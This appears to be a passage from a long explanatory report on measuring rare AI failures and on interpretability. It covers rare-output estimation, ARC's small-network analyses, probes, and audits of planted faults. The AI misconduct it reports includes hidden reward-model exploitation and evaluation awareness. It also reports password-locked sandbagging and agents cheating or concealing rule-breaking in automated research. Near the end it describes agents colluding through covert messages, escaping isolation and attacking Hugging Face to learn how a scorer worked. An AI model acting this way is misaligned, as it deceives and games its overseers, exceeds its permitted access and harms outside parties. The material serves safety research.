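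Even this bound holds only if the tests resemble actual use. Suppose one kind of request always makes a model fail, and it makes up one test in a million but one real request in a thousand. The failure rate in use will be 1,000 times the rate in tests. Users who look for jailbreaks can cause this difference deliberately, because once they find a request that works, they can repeat it as often as they like.

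A model may also distinguish tests from real use by itself, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes did. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025), a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), imagines a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. A tester could change the dates on the news articles the model reads, but a capable model might detect that other details didn't fit. If the model passed a billion tests, the rule of three would correctly bound its failure rate in conditions like those in the tests, but would give no information about its behavior in 2032.

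The other assumption is that the system does not change. When developers retrain a model to correct a fault, strictly speaking, n returns to zero, because the earlier tests were of a different model. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about ordinary software, where a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it fixed. People would have to run the repaired program for a long time to be highly confident that this hadn't happened.

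A model's circumstances can change even when its weights don't. Tests of a model that can only write text give little evidence about what it will do once it can send emails or run programs. New models also make earlier evidence less useful. Airliner designs change slowly, so a new airliner can benefit from its predecessors' service records, but AI models mostly change faster, and companies may replace one within months. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure whether two pieces of software were similar enough for one's record to count for the other, and this is unlikely to be easier for two neural networks.

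### Forecasting failures from near misses

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, try to get more information from each test. A model's answers vary, so a request that it almost always refuses may occasionally get a harmful answer. They call the probability of a harmful answer the request's elicitation probability. An ordinary test records a refusal only as a pass, but this probability shows how close the model came to failing. For a specific harmful answer, researchers can calculate the probability without waiting for the model to give that answer, by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each token in it.

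The researchers found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of requests tends to grow in a regular way as the set gets larger. If Q(n) is roughly the highest probability to expect among n requests, then for large n:

−log Q(n) ≈ C / nᵏ

C and k are positive constants estimated from the ten highest probabilities in the test set. For example, suppose the highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶ among 100 requests and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The formula predicts that it will shrink by another third with each tenfold increase in requests, to about 2.7 and then 1.8. The worst request among 100,000 would then produce the harmful answer about once in 60 attempts, though nobody had seen that answer during testing.

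Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across a wider range of test sizes, the typical error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a standard bell-shaped curve to all the requests instead of concentrating on the worst, had a typical error of about 250. It underestimated the probability 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the new method.

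Jones and colleagues also gave a model up to 100,000 sets of background instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of its highest probability of choosing the bad answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. They acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions might not match what it would do in a more open-ended situation.

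The forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many requests as the tests. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of requests, but checking this directly would be too expensive. They also assumed that future requests would be like those in the tests, so the method doesn't address attackers who adapt. It also wouldn't help with Hilton's imaginary model, because the formula extends a pattern of near misses and that model would have none before 2032.

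### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

ARC is looking for ways to estimate the probability of a failure that testers may never produce. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) began with a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe, in which a small language model picks one particular token as the most likely to come next. They tested models with one, two and four layers on eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish words. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind to find the true probabilities, then chose tokens whose probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so random sampling would usually have found no examples.

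Two of the methods used importance sampling, which searches for inputs that cause the failure and then weights each failure to correct for the search. If p(x) is an input's normal probability and q(x) is its probability during the search, the weight is p(x)/q(x). A failure on an input that the search makes 10,000 times as common therefore counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure.

Another method split the model's final activations for each input into two parts and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 real cases into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which might produce the chosen token even if no real case did. The calculation assumes the two parts are independent, which may not be true.

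Importance sampling gave the best estimates, splitting activations came second, and both did better than random sampling. Searching for failures was therefore more useful than examining the models' internals, at least with these models and this method of examining them.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in internal methods because importance sampling has to find an input that causes the failure, which may be impossible. Their example is a program that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles any input into a 256-bit number. It isn't feasible to find an input that produces a particular number. But someone who knows how thoroughly the function scrambles its inputs can estimate the number's probability at about 1 in 2²⁵⁶ without finding such an input.

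Hilton hopes that something similar could work for the model waiting for 2032. A tester may not be able to write a convincing article from that year, but could randomise the details so that a tiny fraction of articles would convince the model. Suppose three neurons each respond to a different detail, and the model misbehaves only if all three are active. An estimator that used the model's internals might detect the dangerous combination even if nobody had found an article that activated all three. Developers could then select models with a lower estimated risk.

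For this to work, someone has to define the catastrophe and choose a range of inputs that includes its trigger. Real catastrophes would probably involve long sequences of actions, not a single token. When a listener raised this problem, Hilton agreed that handling such sequences sounded "scarily ambitious".

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) has since tested another method on the same kinds of small model, which divides a rare event into a series of more common steps. An event with a probability of one in a billion might require nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance of following the last. The method starts with a collection of possible activations, keeps those closest to producing the chosen token, makes varied copies of them and repeats the process. This lets it approach the failure gradually without searching for text that causes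 it. But it draws the activations from a simplified description of what the model normally does, and errors in that description affect the estimate.

When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat ARC's method of splitting activations on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly matched it on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, ARC's method could do better because its estimates tended to be too high. A developer worried about catastrophe might prefer that bias, but would have trouble knowing how large it was. Wu and Hilton had adjusted all their estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have.

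ARC has moved to simpler networks with random weights. It is looking for mechanistic estimates, which derive a probability from a network's structure instead of from samples. Hilton expects trained models to be much harder, because an estimator would have to find and use all the structure that training created.

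## How much of an AI model would have to be understood

Nanda asked whether researchers would have to understand 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of a model to be sure it had no mechanism for deception. One of his readers suggested running only the part that people understood. If that were 99.9 per cent of the model, a deceptive mechanism in the other 0.1 per cent would never operate, and the understood part might still be good enough to do safety research or to supervise the full model.

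Another reader agreed in principle, but said that published explanations cover at most about 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts of a model they describe. A third reply warned that researchers might keep more than they realised. An autoencoder feature labelled "socks" has a strength, such as 3.1 or 3.7, and the exact number could carry information that isn't in the label. Many parts that make sense separately might also do something unexpected together.

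The remainder could also be large. In a trillion-weight model, 0.1 per cent is a billion weights, about two thirds as many as GPT-2 XL has.

### What a percentage could measure

It isn't obvious what "99.9 per cent of a model" means. Cammarata's estimate for GPT-2 XL counts neurons with one main meaning, which says little about how the neurons work together. Another common approach, as in the autoencoder test on GPT-4, measures how well a model predicts text with a reconstruction in place of some of its activity. If L is the intact model's loss, Lₑ its loss with the reconstruction, and L₀ its loss with that activity deleted, the share explained is:

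(L₀ − Lₑ) / (L₀ − L)

Suppose a model has a loss of 3 when intact, 10 when researchers delete the activity being explained, and 3.35 when they replace that activity with the reconstruction. The explanation then covers 95 per cent of the gap between 3 and 10. If the researchers instead use a crude substitute with a loss of 4 as the baseline, the same explanation covers only 65 per cent of the gap between 3 and 4.

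An average also hides rare cases. Suppose the explanation is perfect except at one token in a million, where the model does something dangerous and the reconstruction's loss is 10 higher. The average loss rises by only 0.00001, so the explanation covers about 99.9999 per cent. It would pass the strictest of Nanda's thresholds but miss the dangerous behaviour.

Researchers could instead measure understanding by counting the situations in which an explanation works. A mathematician commenting on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* asked whether there might be a good explanation for each small region of a model's inputs but no single explanation that covers them all. If so, researchers could explain the model's behavior in every conversation they tested and still have no explanation for its behavior in a new kind of conversation.

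### Putting explanations in place of the parts they describe

Gao proposes tests that are stricter than checking whether a label is plausible. Suppose researchers think a feature responds to the names of rivers. In one test, they use only that description to predict how active the feature will be at each word, then replace the real activity in the model with these predictions. If the model performs as well as before, the description has captured what the model needs from the feature. Using predicted activity makes it harder for the feature's exact level of activity to carry information that the description leaves out.

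His other test is whether a circuit is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. It uses causal scrubbing, in which researchers swap activity between inputs that should be equivalent if their explanation is right. For example, if they think one part of a model records only whether a number is even, they can replace its activity on 8 with its activity on 14. If the model then does worse, that part was also doing something the explanation left out.

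Gao says the strongest measures anyone has thought of give every existing method a score of "precisely zero". Researchers therefore use weaker measures and try to make them stricter over time. He worries that few people will want to do this, because a more rigorous result may look no more impressive than an older, looser one.

An explanation that scores zero can still be useful, since researchers explained CLIP's mistake with the labelled apple without explaining most of CLIP. But low scores on these tests are a serious problem for anyone who hopes to run only the understood part of a model. Passing the tests wouldn't rule out a rare danger unless the test inputs included its trigger.

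### Surprise accounting

For *AlgZoo* (January 2026), a collection of very small trained networks, ARC uses a different measure, treating an explanation of a model as a mechanistic estimate of how well the model performs.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* shows how this differs from testing. Suppose a program takes n bits of input, and a rough analysis of its code suggests that its average output is 0, but it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs someone tries. A statistician would infer that the average is close to 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, counting 1 for each tested input and still 0 for the rest, because nothing found in the program's structure suggests that the other outputs are similar. This caution is sensible for a model that might behave well only when someone is testing it, though it seems absurd for most programs.

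ARC judges these estimates partly by how accurate they are for the computing power they use, compared with simply running the model on random inputs. It also uses surprise accounting, which measures how much an explanation leaves to coincidence. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a coin landing heads carries 1 bit. The total is:

total surprise = surprise in the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

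Suppose a logic circuit has eight true-or-false inputs and always outputs "true". There are 256 possible combinations of inputs, so without an explanation the result is as surprising as 256 heads in a row, or 256 bits. The last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" for three quarters of random inputs. Noticing this adds 1 bit to the total but reduces the remaining surprise to 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits. Checking the other gates then shows that one half of the circuit is the exact opposite of the other half, so the output is "A or not A", which is always true. The checks account for 23 bits in all and leave nothing to explain, so the total falls from 256 bits to 23.

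ARC counts a model as fully understood when the total is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to choose the model. If only one random network in 2⁴⁰ would perform as well as the trained one, training supplied about 40 bits of optimisation. If an explanation's total is also 40 bits, training accounts for any coincidence that remains. This is narrower than full mechanistic understanding because it explains only one number, the model's performance on a stated range of inputs.

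### A network with ten parameters

One of the AlgZoo networks has only ten parameters. It reads two numbers, x₀ and then x₁, and has to say which is the second largest, which with two numbers means the smaller. ARC built a perfect version by hand that shows how the task works. It has two neurons, p and q, neither of which can go below zero. After the first number they hold:

p = max(x₀, 0) and q = max(−x₀, 0)

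Subtracting q from p always gives x₀ back. After the second number, the neurons hold:

p′ = max(x₁ − p + q, 0) = max(x₁ − x₀, 0)

q′ = max(−x₁ + p − q, 0) = max(x₀ − x₁, 0)

The network gives the first position a score of p′ − q′, which equals x₁ − x₀, and gives the second position the negative of that score. If the numbers are 3 and 5, the scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first.

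The trained network does nearly the same thing but gets about one pair in 13,000 wrong. To explain this, ARC looked at the second position's score minus the first's, which should be positive when x₀ is larger. If every pair (x₀, x₁) is a point on a plane, the plane divides into six wedges that meet at the origin. Within each wedge the difference has the form:

Δ = c₀x₀ − c₁x₁

Both coefficients are positive, but their values change from wedge to wedge. In four of the wedges, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to prove that the network always answers correctly. The other two wedges contain the line x₀ = x₁. The coefficients there should be identical, but they match only to about one part in 2,048 (2¹¹).

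The network's dividing line is therefore slightly tilted, by about 1/4,096 of a radian in each of these two wedges. The network gives wrong answers in the two slivers between its line and the true one, which together take up 1/2,048 of a radian. ARC's inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, and a full circle is 2π radians, so the error rate is:

1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 / 13,000

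This is very close to the rate ARC measured by running the network. The surprise comes from the checks:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten parameters, and whether each of four is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four wedges | 4 |
| That the coefficients match to one part in 2,048 in each of two wedges | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

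The calculation is nearly exact, so almost no surprise remains. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that training supplied, and is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding. Listing the network's weights at 32 bits each would take 320 bits, so the explanation is much shorter. It also needs only a handful of calculations, whereas measuring such a rare error by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

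But ARC got this result by checking every wedge, and the number of regions can grow exponentially as a network reads more numbers. In a network with 16 neurons that reads ten numbers, each neuron can be on or off at each step. That gives up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, although many may never occur.

### From 32 parameters to 432

The next network ARC studied has four neurons and 32 parameters. It finds the second largest of three numbers and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to avoid checking every region separately, and estimated the network's accuracy about as efficiently as sampling does. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure of that than it was for the smaller network.

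ARC has not fully understood a network of 16 neurons and 432 parameters that finds the second largest of ten numbers with 95.3 per cent accuracy. ARC worked out roughly what five of the neurons do. One holds the largest number before the latest one, and another holds how much the latest number raised that maximum. The other three help to track what the maximum would be with one number left out. This is useful because the maximum changes only when the largest number is left out, and it then becomes the second largest.

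ARC used this idea to build by hand a 22-neuron network that was right 99 per cent of the time, but couldn't show that the trained network worked the same way. Most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to parts of its own design. It also had no way to deal with the errors in its approximations, which mattered more as the neurons became more complex.

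Running the trained network on 10,000 random sequences could measure its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC says that matching that precision by analysing the weights, with the same amount of computing, would be a major research breakthrough, and it has set this as a public challenge.

Two readers tried it. One found a formula that closely matched the activity of four neurons, but only partly understood how the weights produced it. The other, Keane, sorted the neurons into groups such as "comparators" and "wave neurons", and found that disabling almost any neuron greatly reduced accuracy. Keane also found that the network seems to store its answer differently depending on whether the largest number comes before or after the second largest. Someone then asked for the accuracy to be estimated from the weights instead of from observed patterns. Keane posted more analysis but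 wasn't sure it was what ARC wanted. Both readers could describe much of what the neurons did, but neither could yet explain why the network was right 95.3 per cent of the time.

ARC has made more progress with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies simple layered networks with random weights. It calculates the average activity in each layer, how the neurons vary together and some finer statistics, then uses these to calculate the same quantities for the next layer. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this method was more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computing, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

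ARC announced a contest to improve the method, saying that the method breaks down as networks get deeper and that good estimates for trained networks are hard to make "even for tiny models". The contest's first phase used random networks 32 layers deep. One contestant, jamesrahenry, reported in *predicting a network without running* that sampling was still the best approach in that phase. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* describes a second phase with wider networks half as deep.

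### Shah's dilemma

Shah objected to Gao's goal on the grounds that certainty about even one of a large model's answers seems to require keeping all of the model's detail in mind, which no person can do. AlgZoo suggests that memory isn't the only obstacle. The 432 numbers that make up one network fit on a page, but people who can see all of them still don't know how the network works.

It may also be impossible to understand a model from its finished weights alone. ARC notes that most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power can learn more from its code than from running it. If a model's weights were scrambled like this, studying them would reveal no more than running the model. Nobody has shown that ordinary training does this, but ARC doesn't want to rely on finished weights alone, so it hopes to watch training and record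 each piece of structure as it forms.

One reply to Shah is that no person has to keep track of all the detail if a machine can. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes training AI assistants to understand other models. In its main example, one part of the assistant reads a model's activations and compresses them into a short list of concepts. A second part uses only that list to predict what the model will do or to answer a person's questions about the model. The assistant learns from many examples of the model processing web text. People can inspect the concepts and check many of the answers by experiment.

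ARC is willing to accept an explanation that people can't understand. It expects the explanation of a large model to be perhaps as long as the model itself and just as incomprehensible. An algorithm would use the explanation to calculate, for example, the probability of a catastrophe.

These proposals deal with the limits of human memory better than with hidden structure. Training an assistant to predict a model's behaviour on web text does little to teach it about a mechanism that web text never triggers. People can check its answers only in situations they can create, and the assistant is itself a neural network they don't fully understand. ARC's approach wouldn't depend on trusting an assistant's answers, but it needs a way to find the explanations.

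In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director says he thinks good explanations of neural networks very likely exist. He gives less than a 50 per cent chance that finding them is not much harder than training the networks, and about a 10 per cent chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI that is broadly better than people makes its work obsolete.

### Networks that are easier to read

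Researchers could also train models to have less hidden structure. Gao and his colleagues train language models in which most of the weights are zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. He compares their results with a well-known 2022 study of how a small language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The circuit in that study had more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500. The study didn't try to explain the layers between the heads. In the sparse models, about six channels and neurons can account for a behaviour of similar complexity, and a researcher can often understand the whole circuit in a day.

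Gao's team also used a slightly stricter test. To check that a circuit is sufficient, researchers replace the activity of everything outside it with an average. The earlier study averaged over sentences of the kind it was investigating. That average can still contain the information that the sentence involves two people and a gift, so parts outside the circuit may still help the model do the task. Gao's team averaged over all kinds of text, which removes most of that help.

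These results come from new sparse models, so they don't explain the models that companies already use. Gao says that neurons picked at random from the sparse models are much harder to interpret than the ones in his team's circuits. He doesn't expect the method to scale to the most capable models, but he hopes that a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's GPT series, would teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2. He also thinks researchers may be able to use a sparse model to explain a small part of what an existing model does.

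A company could in principle avoid much of Shah's dilemma by using only models that people can read, but it would have to accept whatever performance those models could reach.

### Proving a single property

Someone who wants certainty about one property of a model can try to prove it. In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to pick the largest of several whole numbers. They wrote formal proofs that its accuracy could not fall below a certain level.

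The most direct way to prove the network's accuracy is to run it on every possible input. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, but the proof is very long. The network takes four numbers from 1 to 64, so there are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million. A model that reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, far too many to check. At the other extreme, it takes no work to prove that the accuracy is at least zero. Between these extremes, the researchers shortened their proofs by using what they knew about how the network compared numbers, which let them cover many inputs with one argument.

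The shorter proofs generally guaranteed a lower accuracy, because a proof has to allow for the worst that the unexplained parts could do. Suppose the right answer's score is 10 points ahead, and 100 small side effects in the network can each change the lead by up to 0.2. Together they could remove 20 points, so the proof fails. But if each is equally likely to raise or lower the lead, independently of the others, the chance that they remove 10 points is less than one in a million.

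*max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Gabriel Wu, 2024) took the second approach with the same kind of network and estimated its accuracy by approximating the side effects instead of assuming the worst. The estimate was much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees were, but it can be wrong if the side effects have a pattern nobody has noticed.

This matters most for a deceptive model, whose parts might push in the same direction exactly when it has an opportunity to do harm. ARC therefore wants to break a model into simple pieces that cannot "conspire". It thinks that whenever an assumption of independence fails, some structure explains the failure, and that a good explanation would include that structure. But ARC admits that it doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial case of finding such structure and using it to correct an estimate.

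### When part of a network can stay unexplained

A claim about a model's safety can be supported without fully understanding the network, as the proofs about the number-picking transformer show. The researchers could leave some of the network's behavior undescribed as long as they showed that it couldn't bring the network's accuracy below the guaranteed level.

Suppose a safety claim requires some output to stay below a limit T. Researchers understand one part of the calculation, which contributes u, and know that the rest can add at most B. If u is always below T − B, the claim holds whatever the rest does. Control engineers use the same kind of bound. B matters far more than the percentage of the network that researchers can explain, so an unexplained tenth of the network may be less dangerous than a single unexplained neuron that can add more to the output.

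It is hard to show that B is small in a large network. If each of 50 layers can at most double a disturbance, the only guarantee is that it will grow by no more than a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. The true effect may be tiny, but proving that could require understanding how the layers work together. So although proving a narrow claim about a network's behaviour may in principle take much less than full understanding, it may take nearly that much in practice.

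A common cause can defeat layered safeguards, and an estimate that misses one can put the risk far too low. In an example from ARC, a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. If one hidden trigger causes all three, the chance is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher. Researchers can rely on the lower figure without explaining most of the model if they have good reason to rule out a shared trigger.

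Researchers also have to define the catastrophe they want to rule out. ARC's plan starts with a detector, perhaps built from other AI models, that labels a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. ARC acknowledges that a model cleverer than the detector could fool it. Even a perfect estimate would then give only the probability that the detector labels an output catastrophic, which could be much lower than the probability of a catastrophe.

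## What incomplete understanding of AI models has caught and missed

Researchers can't yet explain a large AI model well enough to put a firm limit on its risk, but they can test whether they know enough to catch particular faults. In some experiments, they plant a fault in a model and ask colleagues to find it. In others, they compare a method for examining a model's internals with a simpler method. Since July 2026, they have also been able to study a serious failure outside the laboratory.

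### A planted objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective. Developers often train assistants using a reward model, a second model that scores answers roughly as a person would. The team gave their assistant invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and to avoid admitting it.

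Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that had its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed. The successful teams searched the training data, questioned the model and used sparse autoencoders to look for suspicious features, and they did not need anything like a full account of the model.

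The result is encouraging, but it does not show which kind of access mattered. The training data included documents that described the flaws, so a team could make a lot of progress by reading them. There were also only four teams. If they were equally able and exactly one was going to fail regardless of access, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the least access.

### A test score that meant too little

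Later that year, Anthropic found a problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that nobody had planted. In one set of tests, researchers put the model in invented situations where it could do something harmful. The measured rate of misbehaviour was 0 per cent, but the model sometimes remarked that the situation looked like a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

To see how much it mattered, researchers looked for a direction in the model's activations that went with recognising a test. A simple way to find one is to record the activations on text that suggests a test and on text that does not, then take the average difference, v. Researchers can subtract some of it while the model works:

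a′ = a − sv

Here a is the original activation vector and s sets how strongly the pattern is suppressed. When the model's recognition of tests was partly suppressed, it misbehaved in about 8 per cent of cases.

A developer who relied on the first figure would have been too confident, and the researchers discovered this without a full account of the model. However, 8 per cent is not the rate to expect in real use. The suppression was partial, so the true rate in such situations could be higher, but subtracting a direction can also disturb other parts of a model's behaviour. The researchers also had a clue, because the model had mentioned its suspicions. They would have had less reason to look if it had recognised the tests without saying so.

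### Simple probes and sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published an experiment on detecting harmful requests to Google's Gemma 2 model, including requests disguised with jailbreaks. It was one of the experiments that made Google DeepMind's interpretability team less hopeful about sparse autoencoders. The simpler method was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the model's activations by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

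The team trained its detectors on 4,046 requests and tested them on 3,850 from other collections, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some of the new requests only looked harmful, such as those that contained dangerous text but asked the model to list synonyms for its key words. Each detector's score was the chance that it would rate a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.

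The linear probe scored 0.999 on the new requests. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. One that used about 20 features did well on requests like those in training but clearly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap between single features and the probe.

The team had expected a few features with clear meanings to carry over to new conditions better than a probe that might fit any accidental pattern. One possible reason for the failure is that the autoencoder discards information. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the model's real activity scored only about 0.002 lower on familiar kinds of request, but 0.04 to 0.05 lower on new kinds. Another possibility is that "harmful intent" is not a simple combination of a few concepts.

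The autoencoder helped in a different way, by exposing a flaw in the data. One of its features responded to question marks, which led the team to notice that only the harmless examples contained questions. A probe could have scored well just by detecting questions. The team corrected the data before the final comparison, so the probe's success was partly due to the autoencoder. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could reveal such flaws about as well, and that autoencoders did not consistently beat simple alternatives as detectors.

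Autoencoders may also miss most of what they are supposed to find. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested them on artificial data built from a known list of features. The autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of the list. Nobody has such a list for a real model, so this test cannot show how much autoencoders miss in real models.

These results are evidence against one tool more than against understanding in general. They also show that a detector can work very well even when nobody can say exactly what it responds to. Even a good detector needs a second check when the harm is rare. Suppose a probe catches 99 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones, and one request in 10,000 is harmful. In a million requests, it will catch 99 of the 100 harmful ones but also flag about 10,000 harmless ones. A developer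 could send every flagged request to a slower, more careful monitor, but could not sensibly treat each one as an attack.

### An audit that the auditors lost

Probes worked less well against people who were trying to fool them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. If a model concealed a dangerous ability, its developer might release it with too few safeguards.

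In the main contest, a red team trained five versions of one of Meta's Llama models. Two of them sandbagged, doing badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The red team used the password to confirm that these models still had the ability. The other three did not sandbag but had distracting habits, such as switching languages or using too many double negatives. A blue team then had to identify the sandbagging models.

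The blue team first spent 160 hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes for deception. It classified only one of the five models correctly, whereas calling all five honest would have got three right. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and accused all three honest models of sandbagging.

The red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model's actual answers, so their mistakes looked natural in the transcripts. The probes did better, correctly indicating deception in one sandbagger across many tests. But the double negatives also triggered the probes in honest models, and the blue team struggled to judge how far to trust the readings. In an easier practice game, where the red team made only a token effort to hide the faults, reading transcripts and prompting the models had mostly been enough to find them.

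In a second phase, the blue team could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored a sandbagger's full performance on that test. This exposed the sandbagger the team had missed, but some honest models also improved, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly.

A developer may be able to learn how dangerous a model could be without knowing whether it has been hiding abilities. The developer can give every model the extra training to draw out hidden abilities, then measure what it can do. But training on one kind of test did not reliably reveal what a model was hiding on another, and the developer needs correct answers to train on. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a password lock may be easier to undo than sandbagging that comes from a model's own goals.

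### Planted faults and natural ones

Evidence from planted faults is limited mainly because they may be easier to find than natural ones. Auditors know there is probably a fault to find. The people who planted it can describe it in a sentence, and usually installed it with a short period of training aimed at one result. A fault that develops by accident during months of training could be vaguer, or of a kind nobody has named. Auditors who found eight out of ten planted faults might therefore find a smaller share of natural ones.

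Taylor and colleagues point out that planted faults can also be harder to find than those that arise on their own. Their red team trained the sandbagging in directly, so the models had no need to reason about it in writing, where a monitor might have read it. A model that developed the habit on its own might reveal it in its written reasoning, but it might also resist the auditors more cleverly than a model that only responds to a password. Because the study had only ten models and one blue team, they do not claim to have measured how often any method works.

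### Fixing faults without explaining them

Developers can sometimes fix a fault they cannot explain if they can measure it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten faults for which public tests already exist, including deception, inventing facts and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong).

For each fault, five agents built from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked side by side for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, used it on a small language model for about half an hour and received a score. Then it tried again, and it could build on what the other agents had found. The score for one test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

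share closed = (new result − old result) / (1 − old result)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests. For three tests, this is the cube root of the three shares multiplied together. A method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two tests and none of it on the third would have an ordinary average of 53 per cent but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent could not succeed by concentrating on the easiest test.

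The agents reduced all ten faults. Their leading methods also improved results on a further test that the agents did not know about. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and mostly held up in longer simulated conversations. But when the agents worked on only one test for a fault, the improvement did not carry over in this way. In a separate trial, an agent used only about 2,400 training examples to bring an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 close to the released model's scores on the ten faults.

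Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas about seven of the faults and gave each researcher up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and each of the agents' winning scores was the best of about 150.

Researchers got the small models to lie or flatter less without having to explain why the models did either. This supports the view that partial understanding is enough for faults that people can describe and measure. It does not remove Gao's worry that a model may learn to avoid whatever the tests detect. The new tests and longer conversations make that less likely, but a sufficiently capable model might recognise them as tests too.

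The automated researchers also needed monitoring. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs, or about 38, and excluded those runs. The figure doesn't include any cheating they missed. Some agents resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, and others concealed a step that broke the rules.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this kind of research could fail even if no agent cheats. Many alignment questions have no test that settles whether an answer is right. Agents could make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents spot, and developers would then trust an unsafe model. Chen and colleagues avoided most of this problem by choosing faults with established tests.

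### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had a fault that nobody had planted. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses, and it intended each agent to work alone without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents instead found ways to leave one another messages through a shared internal service. They then reached the internet and broke into outside systems.

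Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI control, spent six days at OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many recognised that it went beyond their task. A few refused, but of the 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined.

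Most of the agents involved had tasks that were probably impossible, and they were looking for a way to cheat. They had already worked out the answers the test asked for, but they believed an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained them. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their results.

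### What OpenAI had foreseen

OpenAI knew about several of the contributing factors. It had spent about ten years studying reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing the task as intended. It had isolated the agents because it thought some might try to reach places they should not. The test's creators had also said that some of its tasks might be impossible. There were 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

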